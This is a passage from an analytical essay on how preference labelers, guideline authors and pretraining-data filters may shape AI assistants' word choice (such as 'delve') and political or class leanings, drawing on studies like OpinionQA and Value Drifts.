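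Juzek and Ward, both at Florida State University, first listed 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had spread through medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in abstracts that ChatGPT wrote, about 3 times in the abstracts of scientific preprints, and less than once in news text, Wikipedia and medical abstracts. This makes the original training text a less likely source of the overuse, although outsiders don't know exactly what OpenAI trained on.

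They also checked Hern's conjecture against a collection of texts in different national varieties of English, and found no sign that any variety particularly favored the 21 words. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the check could easily have missed a real difference. Most varieties had only about a million words in the collection, and "delve" occurs once or twice per million words in Wikipedia and news text. A country that used it three times as often might supply five examples instead of two, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

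Next, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with several of the 21 words and abstracts without them. They slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could have been due to chance. The preference was clearer when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, perhaps because participants already associated the word with AI. The test was also biased against the words, since ChatGPT had to work them into abstracts whether or not they fit.

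The favored words also changed faster than a national dialect would. In abstracts by a later model, GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to about 1,050. OpenAI may have intervened, or labelers may have started to mark down "delves". The researchers' instructions to the two models also differed, which may explain some of the change.

### A preference of 52.4%

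In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two public versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. The base version was trained to continue text, and the instruct version was also trained on instructions and human preferences. The researchers gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to continue. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the instruct version used it 51 times. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125. The instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used all but one of them more often than the scientists had in their own second halves.

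So the later training gave Llama much of this vocabulary, which is evidence that an assistant's wording doesn't come from the original text alone. The comparison doesn't show which part of the later training was responsible. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, because they know of no evidence that the other steps lead to overused words. But Hern blamed the examples that workers wrote, and the two versions of Llama also differ in their training on such examples.

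To find out whether people prefer such words, the researchers had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts. They removed every version that contained "delve" or any of the other 20 words from their earlier list, because readers had begun to react against those words. From the rest, they chose 30 pairs of similar length and content in which one abstract contained many more of the words that the instruct model favored. The experiment therefore tests Hern's general idea, but not whether people prefer "delve", the word that prompted it.

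The researchers recruited 400 people online, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

In the researchers' main test, which treats every rating as independent, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. But each participant judged up to 20 pairs from the same set of 30, so the ratings weren't independent. Their second analysis allows for this, but the reported result appears to come from testing whether the preference differs from zero, when the question is whether it differs from 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large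 about one time in eight.

The study also had no comparison group. Every participant came from the Global South, so Americans might have chosen the same versions just as often. Juzek and Ward recruited there because technology companies often hire such workers there. They cite, among other sources, TIME's report on OpenAI's Kenyan workers, but those workers aren't known to have compared answers.

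The researchers say that the preference could come from the participants' age, location or dialect, or from the task. Labelers tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the model may have learned the English of a younger generation rather than of a particular region. Labelers who skim unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, deadlines and pay by the task could influence an assistant's vocabulary more than the labelers' national origin does.

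### How a small preference can grow

If the preference is real, it could have a large effect on an assistant despite its size. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a version that labelers choose 52.4% of the time has a score advantage of

ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

Training that reaches its theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of the favored version by e^(0.096/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes the favored version once for every 100 times it writes the plain one. With β at 0.1, the odds rise 2.6 times, and the trained model would still write the plain version far more often. With β at 0.02, the odds rise about 120 times, and it would write the favored version slightly more often. Both values of β are illustrative, and the experiment doesn't show what value any company used.

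Hiring more labelers doesn't necessarily dilute such a preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that independent errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, while a tendency in one direction remains. Suppose labelers are normally split evenly between two styles, but 20% of the labels come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of them. The overall rate for that style rises to 53% and stays there however many labels the company buys under the same conditions.

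Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on labelers under stress. They hypothesize that distressed workers may prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If so, an assistant's counseling tone would partly reflect working conditions, regardless of the labelers' class or culture. Most of the evidence of distress they cite comes from content moderation, not preference labeling.

A low β also amplifies the preferences that guideline authors ask for. If labelers follow a rule 90% of the time, the answer that obeys it scores about 2.2 higher, and a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds by more than three billion. The labelers' own slight preferences therefore matter mainly when two answers satisfy the guidelines equally well. This happens often with word choice but less often with medical referrals, which companies may cover with explicit rules.

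In the Llama experiment, participants chose the abstract with more favored words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", which fits this account badly. If Meta's labelers had felt the same way, training on their choices should have made such text rarer, yet "nuanced" was the word whose use grew most between the two versions of Llama. Participants may have learned to see the word as a sign of AI writing, or Llama may have acquired it in some other way. The paired abstracts also differed in many words, so the result doesn't measure the effect of any single one.

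### Word choice and values

Even if African labelers gave ChatGPT the word "delve", they may not have given it their opinions. A Nigerian accountant and a Californian lawyer can both use the word and disagree about euthanasia. Guidelines also rarely cover individual words but often cover controversial subjects in detail, so labelers' influence on vocabulary is a poor guide to their influence on moral or political answers.

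Word choice could still matter to the class account. If hurried labelers reward "underscore" because it sounds educated, they help give the assistant a professional register, whatever their politics.

Safety ratings seem closer to values, but people don't always give the same rating twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many labels express no stable preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to the same or nearly the same exchange. In 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

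In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When a request was reworded without changing its meaning, a person's ratings differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time. One participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0. The rating apparently depended on the wording, though the participant surely had a view on nuclear accidents.

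The researchers also sorted 44 cases in which people gave inconsistent scores to identical exchanges in PRISM. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference, often because there was little in the exchange to have a preference about. That percentage applies only to the inconsistent cases they selected, not to all labels.

Labelers have less influence on an assistant when they choose answers without a real preference. Suppose that, after some thought, 60% of labelers would prefer the more cautious of two answers, but half of all labels are effectively random. The cautious answer then wins only 55% of the time, and its score advantage falls from 0.41 to 0.20. With β at 0.1, training would multiply its odds by about 7 instead of 58. The model would keep more of the habits it learned from its original training text.

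Inconsistent labels can also push an assistant in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. A company that used everyone's ratings could therefore build a more permissive assistant, even if few raters held firmly permissive views. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so this distortion wouldn't clearly represent the outlook of any social group.

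Labels still carry some meaning despite these findings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Choosing between two visible answers may also be easier than scoring each on a 100-point scale, because labelers don't have to remember how they used the scale before. As a precaution, Anthropic's 2022 project dropped every comparison in which the worker had marked the weakest available preference.

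Labelers can also be consistent in their ratings and still understand the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would label sincerely, and the assistant would learn a mixture of the two meanings. Anthropic's instructions in 2022 left room for this difference. Asking labelers to rate the same answers again wouldn't reveal it, so researchers would have to ask them what they understood "helpful" to mean.

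## Whether labelers and guideline authors learned the same formal English

A labeler who earns a dollar an hour in Nairobi and a guideline author in San Francisco may both have learned at school that a paragraph opens with its main point and that a serious answer avoids slang. If most labelers had that kind of schooling, the contrast between the two groups is exaggerated, and they may like much the same prose. There is a fair amount of evidence about labelers' education, but it is much harder to tell whether people who write alike also want the same things.

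### How many labelers have degrees

OpenAI's researchers sent InstructGPT's labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Ten had an undergraduate degree, seven had a master's and two had only finished high school. The nationality percentages OpenAI published fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Most came from countries much poorer than the United States.

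The sample is small, and graduates may have been more willing to answer. If none of the other roughly 21 labelers had a degree, the share for the whole team would be about 43%, and if all of them did, it would be 95%. The team also wasn't typical of data workers. Applicants had to write replies that satisfied the researchers, which favors practiced writers. Of the 19 respondents, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, while many Sama workers in Nairobi said theirs was unfair.

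Larger surveys cover data work of all kinds, so they can't show who compares chatbot answers. In *What if decent work was universal?*, Rani, Muhindi and colleagues, several of whom work for the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, draw on a global survey of workers on task platforms and a survey of 260 workers in Kenya. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed platform workers, who earned an average of $1.22 an hour. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a small survey of Kenyan data workers, conducted with the country's Data Labelers Association around the time Meta ended its contract with Sama.

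| Workers | With a degree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labelers | 17 of 19 | OpenAI's survey |
| Platform workers in developing countries, 2017 | About 70% | Rani and colleagues |
| Platform and outsourcing workers in Kenya, 2022 | About half of 260 | Rani and colleagues |
| Platform workers in Egypt | At least 70% of 671 | Raymond and colleagues |
| Sama workers and managers in Kenya and Uganda, 2023 | 30 of 46 | Muldoon and colleagues |
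| Data workers in Kenya, 2026 | Most of 57 | WageIndicator |

The 70% for developing countries is higher than the 57% that Raymond and colleagues cite from the ILO for data workers worldwide. If both figures come from the same survey, as seems likely, data workers in developing countries were more likely to have degrees than those in rich ones.

Many of these degrees are in technical subjects. Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), in *Development of AI*, report that more than half of workers in India and 40 to 50% in Kenya had an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Engineering courses don't teach tactful letter writing, though the Ehrenreichs counted engineers as professionals. Companies that hire labelers may treat a degree mainly as a sign of general ability. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes a test of AI agents that operate a computer, for which a vendor supplied workers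 from India, Nigeria, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The vendor generally looked for at least a bachelor's degree even in the "non-technical" group, where 40% had engineering degrees.

The evidence for the Philippines is thinner, although Filipinos were one of the two largest groups in the InstructGPT survey. Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* says the country has long attracted outsourcing because of its young, English-speaking population. Freelance data work on Upwork, where OpenAI found some of its labelers, has become highly competitive among Filipinos, so clients can probably insist on good English without paying more for it. One employer, advertising AI training work on the careers site Prosple, asked Filipino applicants for a bachelor's degree in Filipino, creative writing or a related subject. It evidently wanted people who write well, but the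 advertisement is little evidence of what English they had learned.

### Workers from poor districts

Some firms' recruiting should produce a very different workforce. Impact sourcing means hiring disadvantaged people for outsourced work to reduce poverty, and Sama was one of its pioneers. Sama told Muldoon and colleagues that it chose entry-level workers by their past earnings, employment, educational opportunities and neighborhood. It gave priority to people who had lived below the poverty line or had never held a formal job. One worker told the researchers about spending two years as a street kid. Someone with that history is unlikely to have had the same schooling as a policy lawyer.

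Yet 30 of the 46 people interviewed at Sama had degrees. The 46 included quality analysts and managers, so the share of ordinary workers with degrees was probably lower. If, say, 15 of the 46 held senior jobs and all 15 had degrees, then 15 of the other 31 had degrees too, which is about half and close to the ILO researchers' figure for Kenya. Sama's recruits could also be both poor and well educated. Nairobi has a highly educated population and very high youth unemployment, and an unemployed graduate may well live in a poor district.

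Joan Kinyua, who leads the Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute, "We all have university degrees." This is an exaggeration, since about half of the Kenyans in the ILO researchers' survey had no degree. Workers without degrees are the most likely to lack the guideline authors' schooling. But most of Sama's work in 2023 involved images, which take little English to label. A client who wanted workers to compare essays would probably screen applicants for writing ability, as OpenAI did, and many of those with the least schooling would fail.

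### What Kenyan pupils learned to write

People can also learn formal English long before university. In a 2025 essay, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang recalls spending days on a proposal and then being told that it sounded a little like ChatGPT and needed a "more human touch". He replies that ChatGPT writes like him, or like the millions of Kenyans who went through the same schools.

Olang traces his style to the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, an exam at the end of primary school. Pupils had forty minutes to write a composition, and the mark, out of 40, could decide which high school they got into. Teachers drilled them for at least three years beforehand and read the best past compositions aloud as models. A good composition opened with a proverb, built each paragraph around a topic sentence and returned to the proverb at the end. It also used phrases like "trudge wearily" instead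 of "walk".

He sees this as the English of the British Empire, which colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters used as a mark of education. After independence it became a marker of class and gave access to university and corporate jobs.

Olang attributes ChatGPT's use of this English to its training text and doesn't claim that it came from Kenyan labelers. He argues that the model learned from books, academic papers and legal documents, and came to associate authority with precise grammar and logical structure. Kenyan pupils learned from the same tradition, so the two styles have a common source, and neither had to influence the other for them to be alike.

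Zawya carried a report that ChatGPT "was trained mostly by Kenyans", but the documented Kenyan work for OpenAI concerned toxic text, and none of the 18 InstructGPT labelers who gave a nationality was Kenyan.

Olang's explanation is incomplete because he calls the training text overwhelmingly formal, though much of the web is informal. Later training probably made formal English more common in the answers, as it apparently did with certain words in Llama's. Labelers could have caused this by marking answers roughly as their teachers had marked their compositions. They needn't have been Kenyan, since graduates in Manila or Dhaka may have had similar lessons. This is only a conjecture, and Olang doesn't make it.

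The resemblance is also incomplete, since assistants rarely open an answer with a proverb and OpenAI's guidelines warn against sounding stuffy. Olang writes from memory and doesn't compare samples of Kenyan and machine prose. A proper test could use compositions that pupils wrote before ChatGPT existed.

Pupils learned these rules young, which matters for the class account because many of them must have gone on to jobs far from any office. Olang says that the ability to write formal English separated the haves from the have-nots, but people can recognize prose that would earn good marks without being able to write it. Respect for such prose could be common among Kenyans while skill in it remained a sign of class. A labeler needs that skill to write demonstrations, but can favor formal prose when comparing answers without being able to write it.

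### Learning the manner at work

Workers can also pick up a professional manner from an employer. When American and British companies moved customer service to India and the Philippines, call centers there trained agents to soften their accents and follow polite scripts. Some Indian firms gave agents English names to use on the phone. Agents might speak quite differently at home, but customers heard the manner that the client company had ordered. Indian call centers hired many graduates, so this training often built on English the agents had learned at school.

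Labelers have an easier task than those agents in one respect, because they only have to recognize the client's manner in a text, not perform it in a live conversation. But their choices can have effects that last much longer than a call, since they can affect how an assistant answers people for as long as the company uses the model. Labeling also shares some management practices with call centers. The Prosple advertisement includes "average handle time per job" among the worker's targets.

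Ahmad (2026) argues in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* that large subcontractors control workers partly by "cultivating cultures of professionalism". She mentions this alongside keeping productivity up and resistance down. A worker who takes pride in being professional may check her own work carefully and think it improper to complain. Ahmad also connects how companies organize this work to the offshore call center.

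Ahmad's main example is content moderation, the job of deciding which posts a platform should remove. In 2020 the contractor Cognizant gave up its moderation work for Meta, and in Hyderabad most of the workers on the project moved to another large subcontractor. She writes that a new employer typically keeps the surveillance, low pay and poor prospects of the old one. Professionalism in this sense brings workers none of the independence professionals expect. She doesn't say what the culture consists of, and it may have more to do with punctuality and discretion than with prose.

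Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama offered workers help with CVs, interviews and presentations, and that many workers thought they had gained useful skills in communication and office management. Recruits from poor districts could therefore have learned some of the professional manner on the job, though labeling images gave them little chance to pass it on to a chatbot.

Kenya's trade in student essays shows that people can learn a profession's register without training in that profession. Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* (2023) profiles Langat, a mathematics graduate who couldn't find the statistics or teaching work he wanted. Though he hadn't studied nursing, he wrote essays for students abroad, mostly on nursing and healthcare, and usually earned $200 to $300 a month per student. An American customer of other Kenyan writers said that his professor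 didn't flag most of their work. A labeler could similarly reward the language of doctors or lawyers without sharing their status, and perhaps with little idea of whether the advice was right.

### Same English, different interests

A labeler who writes like a professional may still not have a professional's working conditions. Rani and Williams, in *The human cogs in the AI machine*, distinguish the "algorithmic labour" of well-paid professionals who develop and maintain AI systems from the "data labour" of people who prepare the data. Surveys in Kenya and India found that power imbalances and a lack of transparency harmed data workers' well-being and pay, whether or not they had advanced degrees. Most of these graduates count as workers under Wright's test, which classifies people by what they control at work.

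Professionals use their credentials to claim authority, but a degree may not help a data worker. Some Egyptian workers told Raymond and colleagues that they might get more tasks if they hid theirs. "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?" one asked. A woman in India who labeled medical scans said she relied heavily on her tenth-grade biology, according to Rani and colleagues' 2024 brief. This is de-skilling in the Ehrenreichs' sense, except that these workers never held the skilled version of the job.

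Many labelers had hoped to enter a profession. Outsourcing firms in Kenya and India attract graduates by promising that they will eventually become data scientists. One Indian worker realized after three months that labeling car images had nothing to do with the data science course she had taken. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan finance graduate who appeared on The Gig Work Podcast, took a data job in 2018 after failing to find a traditional one, and later co-founded the Data Labelers Association.

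Labelers who hope for promotion could be more attentive to professional norms than their pay would suggest, because they have a reason to learn what managers like and may come to like it too. Those who are disappointed could become less attentive. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) interprets African data workers' demands as a struggle for recognition, including "professional acknowledgement". But people can want recognition as skilled workers without wanting to become managers or think like them.

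Kinyua, for example, shares the companies' language but not their interests. She told the AI Now Institute that fluent English and university degrees make young Kenyans "cheap, quality labor" for technology companies. She wants workers to know who they work for, and recommends naming and shaming companies because the law doesn't hold them to account. She doesn't distrust all institutions, since she also campaigns for legal rights and social protection. Still, she probably wouldn't be satisfied with an assistant that told an underpaid worker to raise the matter through the proper channels.

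As the head of an association, Kinyua may be more critical than most labelers, but ordinary platform workers also have conflicts with their clients. One Egyptian told Raymond and colleagues that workers were banned after complaining together about a rate cut. Another refused tasks that went against their morals. Olang uses the formal English he learned at school to criticize the empire that brought it to Kenya.

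An experiment could separate register from outlook. Suppose a user asks an assistant what to do after her employer cuts her hourly pay. In one pair of answers, both give the same advice, one formally and the other casually. In a second pair, both answers are formal, but one suggests meeting with human resources and the other suggests organizing with coworkers. Researchers could show both pairs, without guidelines, to salaried professionals, graduates who do piecework and pieceworkers without degrees.

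If schooling teaches people only a register, the two groups of graduates should agree about the first pair but may well disagree about the second. If it also teaches them a professional outlook, they should agree about both. Graduates who use formal English only because a client wants it might choose the casual answer when nobody is checking. The surveys of degrees can't show which of these is true because they don't include data on which answers people choose.

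Register and outlook may be harder to separate on controversial subjects. A labeler may have learned at school that a good essay gives both sides of a question in a calm tone and ends with a neat conclusion. If she applies that format to an answer about rent control, she may reward neutrality simply because the answer looks well constructed, even if she has firm views about landlords.

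## Whose outlook models show when tested, before and after training on feedback

Labelers and guideline authors may both influence a model's outlook less than the text it learned from first. That text includes books, journalism, encyclopedias and academic papers, mostly written by educated people. Later training may only select from what the model has already learned. If so, labelers who compare answers are mostly choosing between pieces of professional prose.

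Developers add to this effect when they decide which web pages to keep. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The filter scores how closely a page resembles books, Wikipedia and articles popular on Reddit rather than a random sample of the web. In a public copy of the Reddit article collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and The Guardian supplied the most.

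The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Opinion pieces that used "I" or "you" tended to score about 5 percentage points lower, and pieces twice as long tended to score about 9 points higher. The filter favored long, impersonal writing, though nobody had designed it to favor professionals. Its scores didn't correspond to other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes.

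This evidence is indirect because the census data describe the area around a school, not the students who wrote the articles. All the schools also used the same website template. But many developers have built filters on the same principle. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists 16, several of which take Wikipedia, books or educational text as the standard.

One of these filters also makes it harder to separate the influence of the original text from that of later training. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens of web text that a classifier judged educational. The classifier was trained on ratings by an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama. Meta's labelers and guideline authors may therefore have indirectly influenced the text on which other companies' models are first trained. Developers have a practical reason to use such text, since models trained on it do better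 on exam-style benchmarks.

Tests can show whether an assistant's outlook is present before training on feedback or mostly appears afterward. If the outlook comes mainly from the original training text, it should be present before. Juzek and Ward's comparison of two versions of Llama suggested that the model's preference for certain words comes from later training, but opinions may have a different source. Most of the tests measure opinions, because polls show which people hold them.

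### OpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used American opinion polls to test models. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on topics from abortion to automation, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs without assigning the models a persona. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option rather than collecting written answers.

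They then measured how far the model's distribution of answers was from each group's. For a question with N options on a scale, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the options run from "a great deal" to "not at all" in four steps, and a group divides equally between the first two. A model that always picks the first option is half a step away on average, and scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A model that always picks the last option is 2.5 steps away and scores 0.17. The final score for a group is the average over all questions.

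The models without feedback training were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The scores of two OpenAI models show the change:

| Group | davinci, without feedback training | text-davinci-003, with feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
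| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The feedback-trained model was further from all five income groups, although people often describe this result as a move toward educated liberals. The distance grew by 0.109 for the poorest group and 0.069 for the richest, so the model ended up slightly closer to the richest than to the poorest. One reason the distances grew is that text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, while the members of any real group disagree. It put over 99% on approving of Joe Biden, which Santurkar and colleagues call a caricature of liberal opinion.

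This certainty could also affect which group a model most resembles. A model that spreads its probability evenly will resemble a divided group, and a model that always picks one option will resemble a group that agrees on it. If poorer Americans disagree with one another more than richer ones do, davinci could resemble poorer Americans and text-davinci-003 richer ones even if neither model had the outlook of a particular class.

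Still, the results count against the simplest version of the argument that models get their outlook from the original text. If educated authors had passed on their opinions, the models without feedback training should have been closest to educated people. The original text may instead have given models an educated way of writing and a broad mixture of opinions, since the web includes far more than newspapers and encyclopedias.

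Feedback training doesn't have the same effect on every company's models. AI21's feedback-trained model still matched the opinions of people earning under $30,000 (0.813) more closely than those of people earning $100,000 or more (0.790). The contrast with OpenAI's models must come from differences in the companies' labelers, guidelines or methods, or in their starting models. Both companies had described their models incompletely, so Santurkar and colleagues couldn't be sure that every model they classed as untrained had received no feedback training.

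*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* notes that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly young and had degrees. It warns against using the results to infer who labeled the data for OpenAI's commercial models, because their data and workers were not public. The resemblance also can't show whether labelers or guideline authors shaped the models' opinions, since either group could produce it if they had similar schooling. Most of the labelers whose nationality is known weren't American, so the labelers explain the result only if graduates in Dhaka or Manila share the opinions of American graduates.

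The models' answers matched different groups on different topics. Those of text-davinci-003 were liberal overall but closer to conservatives' answers on religion. Averaged across traits such as income and religion, the group it matched best overall was also its best match on only 57.5% of topics. Multiple-choice answers also don't necessarily predict what an assistant will say in conversation.

### Newer models

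The liberal lean has held up better than the resemblance to affluent, educated people. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) put 1,506 Pew questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and scored its answers in much the same way, finding scores of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. The paper grouped Americans by party and ideology, so its result has no bearing on income or education.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) scores how closely Claude 3.5, OLMo 2 and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba match people with different levels of education. On a 100-point scale, the average scores for six education groups ranged only from 82.3 to 84.0. The models best matched people with some college but no degree, followed closely by those with postgraduate degrees. Claude was furthest from people who hadn't finished high school, but OLMo was closest to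 them. However, the researchers had the models state how answers would be distributed, so the scores may show how well a model can describe public opinion rather than what it answers by default. The scores neither confirm nor refute the 2023 finding about class.

Some newer models also take sides less often after later training. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on political questions. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers suggest the developers may have encouraged neutrality. OpenAI also asks for neutrality on such questions in its Model Spec, whereas text-davinci-003 usually gave one definite opinion. The tests differ, but these results suggest later training can make a model more or less opinionated, depending on what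 the developer rewards.

The strongest evidence that political leanings come from the original text concerns Olmo 3, an open model whose developer publishes the data from each stage of training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used other models to classify samples of these data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main body of web text, 6.3 to 1 in the demonstrations and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. Only a small share of each dataset was political.

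The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. Before any training on demonstrations or preferences, Olmo 3 leaned the same way as its later versions, though on two of the eight policy issues its lean was too weak to distinguish from none. Across the eight issues, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.88 on average.

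That correlation can't show which stage produced the lean, because all the datasets leaned the same way. The positions in the four collections of original text had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would appear to follow any of them. There is better evidence in the timing, since the lean appeared before the later training, although Ceron and colleagues could test this in only one family of models.

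A left-leaning position also isn't necessarily the outlook of professionals. The models generally supported a larger welfare state and opposed free-market economic policy, and a warehouse worker could easily agree with both. These answers are hard to reconcile with ZNetwork's complaint that ChatGPT promotes the ideology of the ruling class.

Base models, which have had no later training, are hard to poll because they may continue the text of a question instead of answering it. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 yes-or-no questions it was given. Such a model would seem to agree with whichever group says "no" most often. Ceron and colleagues reduced this problem by also asking about reworded and reversed versions of each statement, collecting 2,160 answers per statement.

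### Demonstrations and comparisons

Studies that only compare a model before and after later training can't separate the influence of the people who write demonstrations from that of the people who compare answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked small Llama and Qwen models through both training on demonstrations and training on comparisons. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the subject.

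Most of the change came from the demonstrations and happened early. The researchers trained one Llama model on demonstrations from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and had nearly peaked after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, neutral answers hardly changed and supportive ones rose by 15 points. These results matched the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

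The WildChat result shows that a model can learn a position from another assistant without any new human judgment. GPT-3.5's neutral answers presumably came from OpenAI's training, and the new model learned them from conversations that its developers might have chosen simply to teach it to follow requests.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, one of them from Anthropic's 2022 project. On climate change, two of their three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points, so their conclusion that this stage does little to change a model's positions is somewhat too strong. On abortion and immigration, the changes were at most 18 points.

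The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. Labelers who compare two neutral answers about immigration can make the assistant more formal or friendlier, but can't make it take a side. When the researchers built pairs with opposing positions and marked the answers supporting immigration as better, one training method raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, left the positions almost unchanged unless the researchers weakened the penalty.

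The people who compare answers may influence an assistant's manner more than its opinions, while the people who write or select the demonstrations influence both. Researchers who use class to explain an assistant's tone should therefore look at the preference labels. If they want to explain its politics, the people who write the demonstrations and the staff who decide which conversations to use matter more.

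In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues looked for values in Anthropic's preference data itself. They drew up seven categories of values from academic journals, mostly in philosophy. Five researchers, whose nationalities included American, Indian, Nigerian and Pakistani, first coded the same 200 items and agreed closely. They then sorted 6,501 items by hand.

| Main value in the item | Share of items |
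|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human rights and animal rights | 3.1% |

The researchers calculated the percentages from both the answers that workers chose and those they rejected. The percentages therefore describe what the conversations contained and don't show that the labelers cared about knowledge and not about justice. A user who asks for a recipe, for example, is seeking information whichever answer the worker chooses. Finding the labelers' values would require comparing the chosen answers with the rejected ones. Bhatia and colleagues made that comparison for political positions and found little difference.

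### Reward models

Testing a reward model shows more directly what training on preferences rewards. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven publicly available reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into a distribution of opinions to compare with those of the Pew groups.

The reward models best matched the views of people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high. This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's feedback-trained models. The income result is more secure than the education result, because the rankings of income groups were very similar across the seven models (average correlation 0.91), while the rankings of education groups varied much more (0.42).

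Elle also used PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. The match with PRISM's participants varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. The overall match ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another.

Both sets of findings could be true even of the same system, because training exaggerates small differences in score. Suppose a reward model scores one answer 0.2 higher than another. Elle's conversion turns this gap into a 55% to 45% distribution, which resembles the views of a divided group. If an assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with the penalty β set at 0.05 would make it give the higher-scoring one about 98% of the time. Its answers would then resemble those of a nearly unanimous group, which could be a different group. But OpenAI's assistants weren't trained with Elle's reward models,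 so the findings may differ simply because the labels behind each favored different answers.

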